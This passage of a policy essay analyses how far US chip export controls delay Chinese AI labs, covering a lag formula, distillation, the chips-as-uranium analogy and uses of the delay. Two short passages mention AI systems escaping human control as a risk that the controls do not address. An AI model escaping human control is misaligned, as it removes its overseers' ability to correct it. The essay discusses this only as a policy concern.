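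The lag is also longer than the delay that controls caused, because China would probably have trailed somewhat without them. Suppose it would have had half the leader's computing power. With g = 2 and a = 10, it would have been about three months behind instead of eight, so the controls would have caused about five months of delay. At those rates, each halving of China's computing power adds a little under three months. If a is as high as 10, even a severe chip shortage causes a fairly short delay.

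The delay could grow, though, if American labs keep adding computing power faster than Chinese labs do. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on computing is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. If the leader's computing power quadruples each year while China's doubles, f halves each year. The lag for each new capability would then grow from eight months to about eleven after one year and thirteen after two. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the gap may reach nine months and cites both export controls and a crackdown on distillation.

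The formula omits several things, including distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. In an early demonstration described by Epoch AI, a distilled model kept 97 percent of the original's abilities for 3 percent of the computing. According to Osmonbekov (2026), *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, American agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts think greater efficiency also explains their progress. Stealing a model's weights would shorten the lag further. A chip shortage may itself push engineers to find ways to use less computing, which would raise *a* for the side short of chips.

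The formula also omits factors that would make the lag longer. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that much of the measured improvement depends on scale, so a lab with less computing power gains less from the same idea. In one comparison, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs thirty times larger. The experiments were far smaller than frontier training runs, so the size of the effect at the frontier is a guess. The formula also assumes the follower learns about each improvement, which may not be true if American labs keep their best methods secret. And it ignores the chips a lab needs to serve its customers.

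### Should governments treat chips like uranium?

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) says governments should "treat advanced AI chips like we treat enriched uranium". Governments can count and track chips, unlike algorithms or data, because chips are physical objects that are hard to make. Computing power also largely determines what a model can do, and the paper cites a correlation of over 95 percent between the two.

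Hendrycks and colleagues would require a licence that records every high-end chip and its recipient, with inspectors and tamper-evident cameras to check that the chips stay where they should. Chips could also estimate their own location from signal delays and shut down in the wrong country, which uranium cannot do. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that such features would reduce smuggling but not end it.

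But *Superintelligence Strategy* aims this plan mostly at terrorists and small hostile states. Between great powers it relies on deterrence, in which each state knows that its rivals would sabotage any AI project that threatened their survival. It considers it implausible that American companies could secure their models against a superpower's spies. The paper is therefore weaker support for using chip controls to delay China than its uranium comparison suggests. Sabotage has a mixed record too, as Iran's recovery from Stuxnet showed.

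In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argues that the comparison fails for the people Hendrycks and colleagues most want to stop. A terrorist does not need the best model, only one good enough to help with a particular attack, and that level soon becomes cheap. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Tracking large stocks would work at first, but inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. In AI, she writes, a task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later.

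Hendrycks and colleagues cite a correlation showing that models built with more computing power tend to be better. This does not answer the objection, because the computing power needed for a given capability can still fall every year. But Toner may overstate the contrast with nuclear weapons. The amount of uranium needed for a weapon has stayed much the same, but centrifuges made enriching it far easier than it was in the 1940s, so nuclear controls have faced a slower version of the same problem for decades.

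One reply to Toner is that defenders will always have better models than attackers, so they could use the newest models to find software flaws or design vaccines before older models spread. Toner thinks this will work to some extent in some cases, but that it takes preparation. For example, a better model doesn't help a hospital that runs outdated software and hasn't installed the model.

Toner also limits her argument. She considers export controls useless for stopping someone from running eight chips in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build clusters of hundreds of thousands. Her case against nonproliferation also doesn't cover the risk that AI systems escape human control. She would therefore consider chip controls for the frontier, where Hendrycks and colleagues rely mainly on deterrence. They would use chip controls against terrorists, where she expects them to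 fail. The formula supports her view, because a high value of a brings any fixed capability within reach of small groups, while a country that wants to match the newest models still needs a great many chips.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* stresses that nuclear nonproliferation took inspections, decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation. It adds that governments could enforce the rules to some extent because bomb makers needed enriched uranium, which gave inspectors a physical bottleneck to watch. Advanced chips are a similar bottleneck for training a frontier model, but much less of one for running a copy.

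Barnett would respond to falling training requirements by slowing their decline. In the plan he analyzes, governments would ban training above a set amount of computing, move large clusters into monitored data centers, and restrict research that makes powerful models cheaper to train. He wants governments to prepare early because an algorithm is almost impossible to take back once discovered. The plan resembles the NPT and its inspectors more than a suppliers' group. It would need China's consent, which the current chip controls do not require and may make harder to get.

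### What to do with the time

A delay is useful only if governments achieve something during it. While South Korea waited for a reprocessing plant, the United States pressed it into giving up its weapons program. North Korea's plutonium freeze produced a longer delay than most export controls did, but it ended without a settlement.

The purpose of the delay is less clear for chips. Toner told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that there had been "very little clarity and very little agreement" on the goal of the controls. If the goal is to keep the best AI away from China's armed forces, each month of delay has value in itself, and the nuclear comparison fits well. Anthropic argues more broadly that democracies must lead in AI and should not squander their advantage in computing power, though it competes with Chinese labs and so has a commercial interest in that conclusion. Bauschard (2026), in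 *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks which capabilities it must lead in, by how much and for how long.

If the worry is terrorism, the purpose of delay is to strengthen defenses. Toner calls the period between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". Governments could use it to screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment or help power and water companies secure their networks. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already argued that controlling who develops AI becomes less feasible as developers multiply, so societies should also learn to reduce the harm. Export controls on China lengthen this buffer only if Chinese labs would otherwise have been the first to release the capability to everyone.

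The nuclear comparison is least helpful if the danger is losing control of AI. Nuclear suppliers tried to delay new countries from getting the weapon. Chip controls delay Chinese labs, but American labs would probably be the first to build a system that could escape human control, and the controls don't slow them. A lead over China gives more time for safety work only if American companies use some of it to slow down.

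In September, Anthropic's chief executive argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) for slowing the improvement of AI models so that risk prevention could keep up, and for making "wise use of the time we gain". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, added principles for legislation and voluntary steps by Anthropic. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceX responded favorably. Karpf doubts that the industry should police itself and points out that Amodei's company is winning the race he wants to slow.

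How long American labs could safely slow down depends partly on how their lead over Chinese labs would change once they did. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question for pacing*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) address this by separating what Chinese labs achieve with their own chips, people and data from what they get from America through smuggling, distillation and espionage. If much of their progress comes from copying, an eight-month lead could last longer than eight months, because Chinese labs would soon have little left to copy. If most of it is their own, they could catch up in eight months. The paper singles out distillation because it may contribute a lot and would be relatively easy to curb.

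The United States could also use the time to negotiate with China. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that China would guard its own chips from terrorists if the United States did the same, and the Soviet Union helped found the NSG during the Cold War. But the five-month delay in the example above is short for diplomacy. Negotiators took more than a year and a half to get from the interim nuclear deal with Iran to the final one. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for limits on dangerous AI, much as suppliers once offered reactors to countries that accepted inspections. But China has refused to admit most of the H200s it could have bought, which suggests that it might not give up much for them.
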